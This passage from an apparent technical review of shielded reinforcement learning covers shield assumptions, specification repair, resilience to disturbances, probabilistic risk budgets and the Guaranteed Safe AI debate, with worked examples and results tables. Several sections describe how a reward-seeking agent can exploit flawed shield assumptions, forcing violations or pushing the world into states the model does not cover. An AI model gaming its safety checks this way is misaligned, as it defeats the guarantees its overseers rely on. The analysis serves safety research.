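An engineer can inspect a synthesized controller for tricks like the parked robot, but a shield permits many strategies at once, and the one the agent follows depends on its reward.

Training an agent behind a shield can make a false assumption worse, because the agent may have learned nothing about danger. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield that replaces unsafe actions and credits the agent's original choice with the reward for the replacement. They note that the agent's optimal policy can then include unsafe actions, which does no harm as long as the shield corrects them. Once the game has reached the paradise state, the shield passes these actions on. An agent that only chose from a list of safe actions is not much better prepared, since it has never experienced the results of unsafe ones.

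Forced violations can occur even when a shield enforces only safety. Suppose that a shield for lane changes assumes that the car behind always keeps a distance of at least 10 metres. If the agent pulls in 5 metres ahead of another car, the driver behind cannot keep the assumption, so the shield counts the game as won and allows the manoeuvre. The stricter reading doesn't help, because the assumption fails before any collision. The role swap reveals the problem, since no driver can keep 10 metres from a car that cuts in at 5. A better assumption would be that the driver behind brakes at a certain rate whenever the gap is under 10 metres, which the driver can do whatever the agent does. An agent whose reward depends on arriving early has a strong incentive to find the flaw in the original assumption during training.

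The algorithm of Majumdar and colleagues only partly helps shields that keep a goal reachable. A shield built from their winning region would keep the agent out of states from which it cannot reach its goal. It would not make a parked robot drive on, because waiting one more step never puts the goal out of reach. If the reward favours saving energy, the robot may stay in the obstacle's corner forever without the shield ever intervening. For pure safety specifications, the new algorithm changes nothing. Majumdar and colleagues report that on three benchmarks without "infinitely often" assumptions, both algorithms returned the same strategy whenever one existed.

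### The dispute over world models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing the safety of powerful AI systems on this kind of conditional proof. Its framework has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that supplies a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. A shield is a small example of the same idea, with the abstraction as its world model.

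Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the physical world. Dickson thinks the most serious threats involve processes, such as those in human biology, that nobody can model in enough detail, and starting conditions that nobody can measure precisely enough. A plumber can look up how much water a pipe delivers to the water tank, but nobody has a comparable list of everything that might follow from releasing a new virus.

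Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, answered such criticism in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that the guarantees were always meant to be relative to stated assumptions, and that a model only needs to be good enough for a particular use. Bengio and other colleagues put more weight on uncertainty in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" that would consider many theories about the world instead of relying on one, and that could block another system's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high. This makes a single false assumption less damaging, but it gives an estimate of risk instead of a proof of safety.

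Both sides of the dispute agree that a proof is only as good as its model, and shield researchers such as Könighofer, Baheri and Wei acknowledged in 2026 that their guarantees depend on one. The defenders have the better case where someone can list the possible outcomes, as for a valve or a booking tool, but the critics are more convincing where nobody can, as for the catastrophes that motivated the framework. A more accurate forecast of the environment's usual behaviour would not solve the problem of forced violations. A capable agent that searches for the most rewarding plan its model certifies as safe may find one that is certified only because it pushes the world into situations the model doesn't cover.

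## What can a shield do when the environment breaks an assumption?

In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, a shield allows every action once the environment has left the abstraction. Several methods improve on this. Some only switch to a cautious action or keep a reserve for a few breaches of the assumption, while others go further and change the shield while it is running. Most of these methods must first detect the breach.

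### Detecting a breach

A monitor for a safety assumption is a small automaton that runs alongside the shield, reads each new observation and enters an error state at the first breach. An "infinitely often" assumption has no such error state, so a monitor can at most warn that the event is overdue. In the system of Georgescu and colleagues, such a warning doesn't immediately change the shield. Bloem and colleagues describe methods that tolerate breaches of safety assumptions but take the "infinitely often" assumptions for granted.

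A safety assumption fails at a definite time, but that can be too late for the shield to prevent harm. Suppose the water tank's designer assumes that nobody draws water for at least 20 seconds of every minute. The monitor can't report a breach before the 41st second of use within a minute, and by then the tank may have lost 20.5 litres.

The monitor also depends on what the shield can measure. If a household draws 1.2 litres per second and the gauge shows only one-litre bands, the gauge may not show the breach until the accident happens. A flow meter would show it after one second. But if the agent has just closed the valve at 4.5 litres, detecting the breach that early doesn't help, because the valve has to stay closed for two more seconds and the level falls to 0.9 litres. If the agent had closed the valve at 5 litres, the level would fall only to 1.4, and the agent could then open the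 valve.

### Carrying on or falling back

After a breach, the shield can check whether the current state still lies in the winning region and, if it does, carry on. Suppose somebody draws 2 litres in one second from a half-full tank. The old limits still protect the tank as long as the household then returns to its usual habits. Alshiekh's shield can't make this check, because its game merges all the states after a breach into one.

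Bloem and colleagues call such additions recovery transitions. They let a controller respond to a broken assumption so that it can still keep all its guarantees if the environment satisfies the assumptions again. *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events* (Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit, 2014) builds them into robot controllers so that the robot can continue towards its goals where possible.

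If the state is outside the winning region, the shield needs a fallback action. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, a train must stop before a certain point on the track, and the shield brakes as hard as possible whenever it rejects the driver's choice. A proof shows that this is safe from every state the shield is meant to keep the train in. There is no proof for other states, but hard braking at least reduces the speed of any collision.

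Some systems have no such obvious fallback. If methane and high water occur together, switching the pump on risks an explosion and leaving it off risks a flood, so the designer has to decide beforehand which is worse.

Other methods limit how much goes wrong. Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, synthesize systems in which finitely many violations of the safety assumptions cause only finitely many violations of the safety guarantees. This suits a controller that must grant two kinds of request, but never both at once, and assumes that they never arrive together. If they do, it can ignore one and then continue normally. The property is too weak for a mine because it still allows a finite number of explosions, and even one is unacceptable.

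*DCSYNTH* (Wakankar, Pandya and Matteplackel, 2017) separates hard requirements from soft ones. In one of its schemes, the guarantees are hard whenever the assumptions currently hold and soft otherwise. At each step, the controller picks an output that satisfies the most important soft requirements it can. This may be a poor choice in the long run, because the controller doesn't plan ahead for the soft requirements.

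### Keeping a reserve for k breaches

A shield can also prepare for breaches before they happen. *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults* (Huang, Schewe and colleagues, 2012) proposed k-resilience, a property that would let the water tank withstand any number of short bursts of heavy use, given quiet periods in between. Ehlers and Topcu (2014) adapted the idea to GR(1) specifications, where a fault is a breach of a safety assumption. When a system can tolerate breaches of one assumption only by becoming more vulnerable to breaches of another, their method shows the designer all the best compromises.

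Wakankar and colleagues define a recovery period as a stretch of at least b steps in which the assumption holds. A system is k,b-resilient if it keeps its guarantees as long as at most k breaches occur between any two recovery periods.

The drone grid can serve as an example. Suppose that a gust from the northwest, which its model rules out, would push the drone one cell east and one cell south (or just east in row A), whatever the agent does. Let D(s) be the set of states to which such a surprise can carry the drone from state s, and let W₀ be the ordinary winning region. The states from which the agent can survive k + 1 surprises are then

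Wₖ₊₁ = the winning region of the same game if the unsafe states are U ∪ { s : D(s) contains a state outside Wₖ }

In other words, the agent has to avoid every state in which the next surprise would leave it with too little reserve for the remaining ones. The calculation gives the following numbers of survivable northwest gusts:

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
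| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | lost |
| B | 0 | 0 | lost | lost |
| A | 0 | lost | lost | lost |

From 1C, for example, a northwest gust carries the drone to 2B, which is still winning. From there, it takes three steps north to reach row E, above the building. From the other two cells with a reserve, the drone needs at most two steps after the gust. A drone that starts in any of these three cells is therefore 1,3-resilient.

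The reserve makes the shield more conservative. The ordinary shield accepts ten starting cells next to the building, while the resilient one accepts three. The resilient shield also forbids flying east from 2D, because the drone could end up in 3D, where one unexpected wind would be fatal. If no northwest wind ever blows, these extra restrictions don't benefit the agent.

Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017), in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, assign such a number to every state of a game. They treat disturbances as rare events rather than as moves of the opponent, because an opponent who could cause them at will would often win. They extend earlier work on safety games to games with other goals. Their algorithm repeatedly solves the game without disturbances, and the number of repetitions grows only linearly with the size of the game.

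With liveness goals, there are states from which the agent can survive any finite number of disturbances but not infinitely many. A safety game has no such states, because any accident happens after finitely many steps and so requires only finitely many disturbances.

The number of tolerable breaches can also reveal a mistake in a specification. Ehlers and Raman describe a robot that must visit a target area whenever it receives a signal, and must never hit an obstacle one cell away from that area. They expected the robot to tolerate one movement error, but found that it could tolerate five. The specification allowed the signal only after the robot had declared itself ready, but didn't require the robot ever to do so. Once they added that requirement, the number fell to one.

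### Adjusting the numbers in a fixed proof

A reserve helps when the environment breaks an assumption briefly, but if the environment differs from the model permanently, the shield has to change its limits. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* presents a way to do this without a new proof each time. An engineer proves once that the shield is safe for all values of certain bounds, and a program then improves the bounds using measurements.

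In one version of the train example, the driver commands an acceleration u, but the train actually accelerates by θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield keeps a lower bound for θ and an upper bound for φ. If B is the strongest braking the driver can command, the shield can rely on a braking rate of

b = (lower bound for θ) × B − (upper bound for φ)

A train at position x with speed v can stop before the point e if x + v²/(2b) ≤ e. The shield permits an acceleration only if this condition will still hold at the end of the control cycle.

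For example, a train travelling at 20 metres per second needs 400 metres to stop if it can rely on a braking rate of only 0.5 metres per second squared. If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.8, it needs 250 metres, so the shield can let it keep its speed for another 150 metres.

Measurements contain noise, so each new bound has a small probability of being wrong. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres per second squared. To keep the error probability at one in a million, a bound from a single reading needs a margin of 0.24 metres per second squared, while one from the average of 100 independent readings needs 0.024.

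The shield subtracts each error probability from a fixed safety budget ε. When the budget is used up, the bounds stop improving, but the existing ones still apply. A learned policy may choose how to divide the budget and which readings to combine, but it must choose without access to their values. Otherwise it could pick the most favourable readings and make the brakes look better than they are.

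The main theorem states that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε in every environment that conforms to the shield's model. The method's four case studies include a train that learns to drive on a fixed circuit while its shield becomes more permissive.

The method is better at reducing conservatism than at handling a broken assumption. It starts with cautious bounds and relaxes them as evidence comes in. If the brakes wear out during the journey, θ is no longer constant and the environment no longer fits the model. The theorem then does not apply, and the bounds may be too optimistic.

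### Repairing the specification

Georgescu and colleagues go further and let a program rewrite the assumptions themselves. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A monitor compares each observation with the assumptions. When it finds a breach, it pauses the agent and passes on the run up to that point.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they permit the observed run. The simplest way is to delete the broken assumption.
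3. A synthesis tool tests whether the old guarantees are still realizable under the new assumptions. If they are, the procedure skips the next step.
4. If they are not, the tool computes a counterstrategy, and the learning program weakens the guarantees so that the counterstrategy no longer defeats them. It repeats this with new counterstrategies until the specification is realizable.
5. The tool computes the new winning region, and the agent continues with the new shield.

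In the mine example, the program deletes the assumption that methane and high water never coincide, so it can no longer keep both guarantees in full. It keeps the rule that the pump stays off after methane and weakens the other to "always, if the water is high and there is no methane, the pump runs in the next step".

A theorem states that every repair has four properties:

- The observed run satisfies the new assumptions.
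- The new specification is realizable.
- Every run that satisfied the old assumptions also satisfies the new ones.
- Every run that satisfied the old guarantees also satisfies the new ones.

The theorem does not establish whether the agent was safe when the environment broke the assumption. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees may no longer hold at that moment and that continuing with the old shield could soon lead to failure.

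The theorem also doesn't ensure that the repair gives up the right guarantee. They keep the methane rule because running the pump in methane is highly dangerous, but a repair that kept the high-water rule and ran the pump in methane would satisfy the theorem equally well. Somebody has to specify which rules the program must not change. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) does this for assumptions. Its repair process may change the assumptions about what the robot's skills achieve, but not those marked as "hard".

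Replacing every assumption and guarantee with "true" would also have all four properties. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) makes this point about a similar set of conditions. The program for the mine tries smaller changes first, but it can still give up more than necessary. The 2026 paper shows this with an arbiter that shares a bus between two devices. The arbiter must eventually answer every request, must never grant both devices access at once, and must grant nothing while the bus is locked. Its designer assumed that the bus is never locked. After the bus was locked for a single step, the earlier repair method deleted both this assumption and the rule against granting access to a locked bus.

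A better repair weakens the assumption to "infinitely often, the bus is not locked", which keeps all the guarantees. The paper's improved search found repairs that preserved every original guarantee in its case studies. A drawback of this kind of repair is that no monitor can detect a breach of the new assumption.

### The mine and the submarine

Georgescu and colleagues tested their method in a simulated mine. They trained agents for 200,000 steps in an environment where methane and high water never coincided, then ran them for 20 episodes in one where the two sometimes did. They repeated this with 10 random seeds. A run counted as a success if it satisfied the repaired guarantees throughout.

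| Agent or controller | Success in training | Success in deployment | Reward in deployment | Steps overridden in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without a shield | 0.00 | 0.00 | −672 | – |
| Agent with a fixed shield for both guarantees | 1.00 | 0.00 | −747 | 40% |
| Agent with a shield repaired during use | 1.00 | 1.00 | −765 | 19% |
| Fixed controller from the repaired specification | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1,018 | – |
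| Agent trained to respect limits (CPO) | 1.00 | 0.01 | −780 | – |
| Agent trained to respect limits (PPO-Lagrangian) | 1.00 | 0.01 | −691 | – |

The fixed shield has no action it can allow when methane and high water coincide, so it stops restricting the agent, and the agent runs the pump in methane. This happened at least once in every run, although the agent spent 99% of its time in the winning region. The two agents trained to respect limits have no shield and had learned only the training environment's conditions. The repaired shield reduced its agent's reward only slightly compared with the fixed shield, and it left the agent far more freedom than the fixed controller did.

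The success measure favours the repair, because the repaired guarantees don't require pumping while methane is present. A mine that floods during a long spell of methane therefore counts as a success.

The second test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers at four depths and has to surface for oxygen. The specification requires the submarine never to run out of oxygen and to keep rescuing divers at every depth. The submarine holds at most 64 units of oxygen, and in training it used one unit per step under water. In deployment, consumption doubled once the supply had fallen to 48 units. The agents trained for 10 million steps, with five seeds. Success here means only that the oxygen never ran out.

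| Agent | Success in training | Success in deployment | Reward in training | Reward in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield (PPO) | 0.19 | 0.00 | 142 | 0 |
| Simple shield that considers only the oxygen level | 1.00 | 0.01 | 377 | 0.2 |
| Fixed shield from the original specification | 1.00 | 0.00 | 224 | 0 |
| Shield repaired in advance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 262 | 76 |
| Shield repaired during use | 1.00 | 1.00 | 225 | 59 |
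| CPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20 | 20 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20 | 22 |

The shield repaired during use was as safe as one whose designer had known about the faster consumption from the start, and the difference in reward between them was within the margin of error. The two agents trained to respect limits also never ran out of oxygen, but they earned much less reward.

The repair kept the oxygen rule but gave up the guarantees of rescuing divers at the two deepest levels. The submarine moves 4 units of depth per step, so a return trip to the third level, at a depth of 68, takes 34 steps. The repaired assumption allows a loss of two units of oxygen at any step, so the trip could use about 68 units, more than the submarine can hold. The second level, at a depth of 44, remains within reach.

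### When the first surprise is fatal

Repair can help only if the agent survives the first time an assumption is broken, as it does in both experiments. In the mine, a reading that shows both methane and high water is not yet an accident, because the danger comes from the pump's next setting. The procedure pauses the agent before it chooses that setting.

In Seaquest, the margin is thinner. Consumption doubles to two units of oxygen per step when the submarine has 48 units left. Surfacing from the greatest depth, 92, takes 23 steps, or 46 units at that rate. Suppose consumption doubled at 40 units instead. The original shield would allow the submarine to reach 40 units at a depth of 92, because under the old assumption it needs only 23 units to surface. Once consumption doubled, it would need 46, and no change to the shield could save it.

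This example also contradicts Georgescu and colleagues' corollary that the new winning region always contains the agent's current state. A realizable specification only ensures that the agent can win from its starting position. A submarine that stayed in shallow water from the beginning could satisfy the repaired specification, but that doesn't help one already at the bottom.

Repairs also take time. A simulation can pause during a repair, but a real submarine uses up oxygen while the program searches, and Georgescu and colleagues say the search can become a bottleneck for large specifications. A real system would therefore need a fallback action during the search, such as heading for the surface, and enough reserve to carry it out.

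Neider and colleagues show how to check for such a reserve, but only if the designer can list the possible surprises. For the submarine, the designer would have to anticipate faster oxygen consumption. A shield that had to survive a doubling of consumption at any moment would reserve two units of oxygen for every step of the ascent from the start. It would keep the submarine away from the deepest divers even if consumption never rose.

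## Can probabilities replace the opponent, and what does the worst case cost?

The safety game discards the probabilities in an MDP and keeps only the possible outcomes. A designer who knows how often gusts blow or sensors fail could keep the probabilities, so that a one-in-a-million event counts for less than an everyday one. But this makes a shield less conservative only if the designer also relaxes the requirement that the agent's safety be certain and permanent.

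### Zero risk is the worst case again

If the designer keeps the probabilities and requires a policy that is safe with probability one, that policy is safe on every possible path. If a possible path led to an unsafe state, it would get there in finitely many steps, and at each step both the policy's action and the environment's transition would have positive probability. The probability of following the path to that state is the product of these finitely many positive numbers, so the policy would fail with positive probability.

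The designer therefore recovers the safety game's winning region and the worst-case shield. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) uses the same equivalence for an agent that doesn't know which of several MDPs it is in. Until the agent finds out, it must account for every outcome possible in any of them.

Allowing an arbitrarily small risk instead of requiring zero risk doesn't help either. Chatterjee and Piterman (2018), in *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games*, distinguish winning surely (on every path), almost surely (with probability one) and limit-surely (with a probability arbitrarily close to one). For safety in a finite MDP, all three coincide. Let q be the smallest positive transition probability, and take a state that the backward computation marked as lost in round k. Whatever the agent does there, it moves with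 a probability of at least q to a state lost in an earlier round. Under any policy, it therefore has an accident within k steps with a probability of at least qᵏ. In cell 2A of the drone grid, which was lost in round 3, gusts with a 5% probability give a bound of 0.05³, or one in 8,000, which is exactly the risk of always flying north. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) proves that the three notions also coincide for safety in games between a team of agents and its opponents.

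For liveness goals, probabilities can replace an "infinitely often" assumption, though they can't replace an assumption that rules out an accident. If methane is absent from the mine with some fixed positive probability at each step, independently of earlier steps, then with probability one it will be absent for two steps in a row infinitely often, although a path on which the methane never clears remains possible.

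### Accepting risk or looking less far ahead

A designer can relax absolute safety by accepting some risk or by limiting the number of steps that the guarantee covers. Accepting risk is enough for the drone, because the flight ends once the drone passes the building. It is not enough when the winning region is empty, because the opponent can then force a failure from every state within some number of rounds n. Any policy therefore fails with a probability of at least qⁿ in every n steps. The probability of surviving m such periods is at most (1 − qⁿ)ᵐ, which approaches zero as m grows. Over an infinite horizon, every policy fails with probability one, so no risk threshold below 100% permits any action.

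In the water tank example with heavy use, the household can draw 1.5 litres per second, and a full tank runs dry after at most 197 worst-case seconds in a row. If each second has a one-in-ten chance of being that bad, independently of the others, the probability of such a series is 10⁻¹⁹⁷. It will happen eventually, but no tank will last that long. Könighofer and colleagues usually limit the horizon to h steps because an infinite horizon would make a probabilistic shield almost as conservative as an absolute one. Jansen and colleagues add that errors in a learned model accumulate as the horizon grows.

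A designer can also shorten the horizon and keep the risk at zero. The shield then blocks an action only if it could lead to an accident within h steps, which is equivalent to stopping the backward computation early. With a horizon of one step, the drone in 3B could fly east, because neither 4B nor 4C is a building. From either of those cells, however, every action can end in a building. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) lists this problem among the limitations of its method, which calculates risks while the agent is running. It recommends a horizon longer than the number of steps between two neighbouring decisions.

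### The probabilistic shield

A probabilistic shield needs a risk threshold ε and a horizon h. Let x(s, h) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe, and x(s, 0) is 0 if s is safe. For a safe state and h ≥ 1,

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1), summed over all next states s′

x(s, h) = the minimum of risk(s, a, h) over all actions a

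The shield allows action a in state s if risk(s, a, h) ≤ ε. The risk is calculated on the assumption that the agent acts as safely as possible after a. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the time needed to compute it recursively grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

Suppose gusts hit the drone with a probability of 5%. Every flight leaves the 16 cells beside the building within seven moves, so any horizon of at least seven steps gives the same result. In 4C, flying north leads to 4D, which is safe, unless a gust carries the drone into the building, so the risk is 0.05. In 3B, flying north leads to 3C, which has no risk, or to 4C if there is a gust, so the risk is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The same method gives the following risks, which omit the six cells where both actions have zero risk.

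| Cell | Risk of flying north | Risk of flying east |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0 | 0.01% |
| 2A | 0.01% | 0.70% |
| 2B | 0 | 0.24% |
| 3A | 0.73% | 14.0% |
| 3B | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 3C | 0 | 4.75% |
| 4A | 14.3% | 100% |
| 4B | 9.75% | 100% |
| 4C | 5% | 100% |
| 4D | 0 | 95% |

The worst-case shield allows only actions with zero risk. A threshold of 1% recovers three of the six lost cells (2A, 3A and 3B) and also allows the drone to fly east from 1A and 2B. A 5% threshold adds only east from 3C and north from 4C. In a cell where no action meets the threshold, the toolkit by Pranger and Könighofer allows only the least risky actions. A drone that drifts into 4B would therefore have to fly north.

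The gain depends on how rare the gusts are. If they blew 30% of the time, the smallest nonzero risk in the table would be 1.9%, and a shield with a 1% threshold would block the same actions as the worst-case shield.

### How small risks add up

The recursion evaluates each action as if it were the last risky one, but the agent can take another risk at the next step. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states S0 to S4. In each of the first four, action A leads safely to the next state, while action B leads to a bad state with 10% probability and otherwise to the next state. The total risk over four steps must not exceed 10%, so the agent may choose B once.

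Suppose the agent has reached S1 and wants to choose B. The article compares three rules:

| Rule | Highest total risk over four steps | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Allow B, because the agent can still choose A from then on | 34% | The agent can exceed the limit |
| Allow B only if the agent did not choose it in S0 | 10% | Hard to compute, and counts past risks even if nothing happened |
| Never allow B | 0% | In other models, such caution can block every action |

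Könighofer and colleagues adopt the rule that allows B because it follows the logic of the worst-case shield, which permits any action after which the agent can still satisfy the specification. This is enough for a worst-case shield, since any number of zero risks adds up to zero. With a positive threshold, the shield effectively lets the agent take the permitted risk again at every step. An agent that always chooses B survives all four steps with a probability of 0.9⁴, or 66%. If B carried a 5% risk in a longer chain, a shield with a 5% threshold would let the agent reach a total risk of 64% in 20 steps.

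The total risk can also exceed the threshold by very little. On the drone grid, the riskiest behaviour that a 5% threshold permits from 3A has a total risk of 5.01%, because a drone flying past one building has few chances to take a second risk.

Jansen and colleagues considered a stricter shield that would allow an action only if the risk stayed below the limit even when the agent made the worst possible choices afterwards. They warned that this shield might block every action. In the chain, it would block even A in S0, because choosing B in the three remaining states carries a 27% risk.

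### Keeping the total within a limit

Heck and colleagues prove that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 100%, there is an MDP in which no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with any safe policy. Remembering the risks already taken is therefore not enough to make a shield work perfectly.

In essence, their proof for a limit of 50% has a fair coin send the agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one room has a risk of 50%, which is allowed, but a policy that chooses it in both is certain to fail. When the agent chooses the fatal action in the left room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the safe policy that chooses the fatal action only in the left room. If it allows the action, it must block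 the fatal action in the right room, which interferes with the safe policy that chooses it only there. This problem doesn't arise for a worst-case shield, because zero total risk requires zero risk on every path.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get around the difficulty by making the agent commit itself in advance. Each state carries a budget b, the largest risk the agent may still take. With each action, the agent also chooses a budget b′(s′) for every possible next state. If it picks a single action a, its choices must satisfy

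Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b′(s′) ≤ b

and no budget may be lower than the minimum risk achievable from its state. In the chain, the agent starts with b = 0.1. If it chooses B, the bad state uses up 0.1 × 1, so the budget in S1 has to be zero and only A remains. If it chooses A, it keeps the full 0.1. In the example with the coin, the agent has to assign the whole budget to one of the rooms, or divide it, before the coin lands. This gives the shield the information it would otherwise lack.

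Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total risk stays within the limit during and after training. If the minimum risks are exact, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all safe policies. They tested the method on six tasks with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%, the largest of which was a Pac-Man game whose safety model has over 100,000 states. The agents kept to the limit throughout. They learned slightly slower than unshielded agents on most tasks, and much slower where they had to cross a bridge over lava or walk around it because the direct route was too risky. The budget enlarges the problem the agent has to learn, because each state is now paired with a budget value.

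*RECREG* (2026) more simply fixes a risk allowance for each step, with the allowances adding up to at most the total limit. The agent may act freely only if a backup policy could keep the remaining risk within the current step's allowance. The total risk therefore stays within the limit, but any unused allowance is lost. Splitting the chain's 10% equally among its four steps would give each 2.5%, and the agent could never choose B. *ProSh* (2025) carries a budget from state to state and doesn't require a model in advance, but without one its safety conditions hold only approximately.

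Heck and colleagues instead use the agent's experience to choose which risks to allow. Their online shield starts as a zero-risk shield. After each episode, it adds each choice the agent proposed to the permitted list if even the riskiest policy the extended list allows would stay within the limit. If the agent first proposes the fatal action in the left room, the shield will permit that action in later episodes, but never the one in the right room. The shield can be updated only between episodes, because an update during one could let the total risk exceed the limit.

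Simple shields without memory are still used because they are easier to compute. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one for this reason and acknowledges that the agent may still reach states where the guarantee doesn't hold.

### Two drones

Könighofer and colleagues used a worst-case model in their experiment with the hostile second drone and a probabilistic one in their experiment with the wind. In both experiments, the agent received a reward for arriving and a penalty for crashing.

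| | Second drone | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the hazard | An opponent that tries to collide | A 5% chance in each cell of being blown off course |
| Shields | Absolute guarantee | Thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 over 20 steps |
| Length of training | 120,000 steps | 400,000 steps |
| Crashes in training | None with the shield | Fewer with lower thresholds |
| Speed of learning | Much faster than without a shield | Fastest with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 |
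| Final reward | Similar with and without the shield | Highest with 0.03 and 0.05, lower with 0 |

In the wind experiment, the shield with a threshold of zero is a worst-case shield with a 20-step horizon, as proved above. Only this shield, of the three tested, forced the drone to take the detour.

The worst-case assumption reduced performance slightly for the first drone and substantially for the other, likely because of where the hazards were. The first drone's rival is in one place at a time, so the drone can wait or go around it. The other drone faces wind, which can blow in any cell of the passage between the buildings, and waiting doesn't make it go away. But the experiments used different maps, and nobody trained the first drone with a probabilistic model of its rival, so we don't know whether such a model would have led to an even better route.

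### Cliffs, ghosts and forklifts

The toolkit paper by Pranger and Könighofer reports results for a similar pair of tasks, averaged over five runs. In one, the agent walks along a cliff above lava, on tiles where it has a 10% chance of slipping. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% and no limit on the horizon kept the agent almost entirely out of the lava, and it earned a high reward early in training. An unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in. In the patrol task, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid being caught, so the worst-case shield raised the reward considerably. The cliff task had no zero-risk shield and the patrol task had no probabilistic one, so neither shows how much reward an agent loses with a worst-case shield compared with one that accepts a small risk.

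The same gap runs through the earliest measurements. Jansen and colleagues introduced probabilistic shields in 2018 and presented them at a conference in 2020, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*. They learned the ghosts' habits in the game PAC-MAN from small mazes and calculated risks over ten steps. After 300 training episodes, they compared shielded with unshielded agents:

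| Maze and number of ghosts | Average score without / with shield | Games won without / with shield |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

With three or four ghosts, ten steps were too few to keep the player from being surrounded. In a warehouse with several forklifts, the share of successful runs rose from 16% without a shield to 71% when the shield covered the eight crossings nearest the exit. These results are strong evidence for using some shield, but they don't show that probabilities helped, because Jansen and colleagues did not test a worst-case shield.

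Their 2018 definition also differs from the one above. It allows an action if δ times its risk is no more than the risk of the safest available action, where δ is a fixed factor between 0 and 1. If some action has zero risk, then for any positive δ the shield allows only zero-risk actions. This probabilistic shield is therefore as strict as the worst-case shield wherever the agent can still win the safety game. Heck and colleagues observed this in their experiments.

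### The same task under both kinds of shield

Heck and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, using the corridor, drone and power-management tasks on which their zero-risk shield had allowed between 2% and 99% of choices. They added a variant of the 2018 shield that limits the difference in risk between an action and the safest one, instead of their ratio. For the greedy agent, which ignores safety, the results were:

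| Task | Risk limit | Choices allowed, zero-risk shield | Difference-based shield: failures / choices allowed | Online shield: failures / choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 5% | 2% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 2% |
| Corridor | 20% | 2% | 12.5% / 74% | 12.5% / 94% |
| Drone, smaller map | 5% | 21% | 0.1% / 21% | 4.9% / 25% |
| Drone, smaller map | 20% | 21% | 24% / 100% | 16% / 54% |
| Drone, larger map | 5% | 16% | 0% / 16% | 5% / 25% |
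| Drone, larger map | 20% | 16% | 14% / 92% | 20% / 73% |
| Power management | 5% | 77% | 48% / 100% | 4.7% / 84% |
| Power management | 20% | 77% | 48% / 100% | 6.2% / 87% |

The difference-based shield exceeded the limit in three of the eight cases. In those three it blocked nothing, so the agent failed as often as it would have without a shield. In three others it allowed hardly more than the zero-risk shield. The online shield stayed within the limit and usually allowed more than the zero-risk shield, but at most nine percentage points more when the limit was 5%. It allowed much more in three of the four tasks only when the limit was 20%, a risk few drone operators would accept. The online shield also uses more memory, though never more than 500 megabytes, and answered at least 700 queries per second.

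### When the worst case is cheap

A worst-case shield reduces reward only slightly if the danger is local and the agent can easily keep its distance, as with a second drone in open space, or if a good policy has no use for the blocked actions, as at the top and bottom of the water tank. In these cases the shield can even raise the reward, because the agent does not have to learn to avoid accidents. The shield reduces reward much more if a rare disturbance can strike anywhere along the best route, and most of all if every route is exposed to such a disturbance. Probabilities then help to the extent that the disturbance is rare compared with the risk the designer will accept.

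A few small maps can't show how often each case arises in practice, because whoever draws the map decides how long the detour is. If the passage between the buildings were two cells wider, the zero-risk drone might fly through it too.

The rewards are just as much a choice. Suppose a delivery by the short route is worth 1 and one by the detour 0.8. If the short route carries a 3% risk of a crash with penalty C, it is better only if 0.97 − 0.03 × C > 0.8, which means C must be below about 5.7. If a crash could injure somebody in the street, C would be far higher, and the detour, which looks like a loss in the experiment, would be the better policy.

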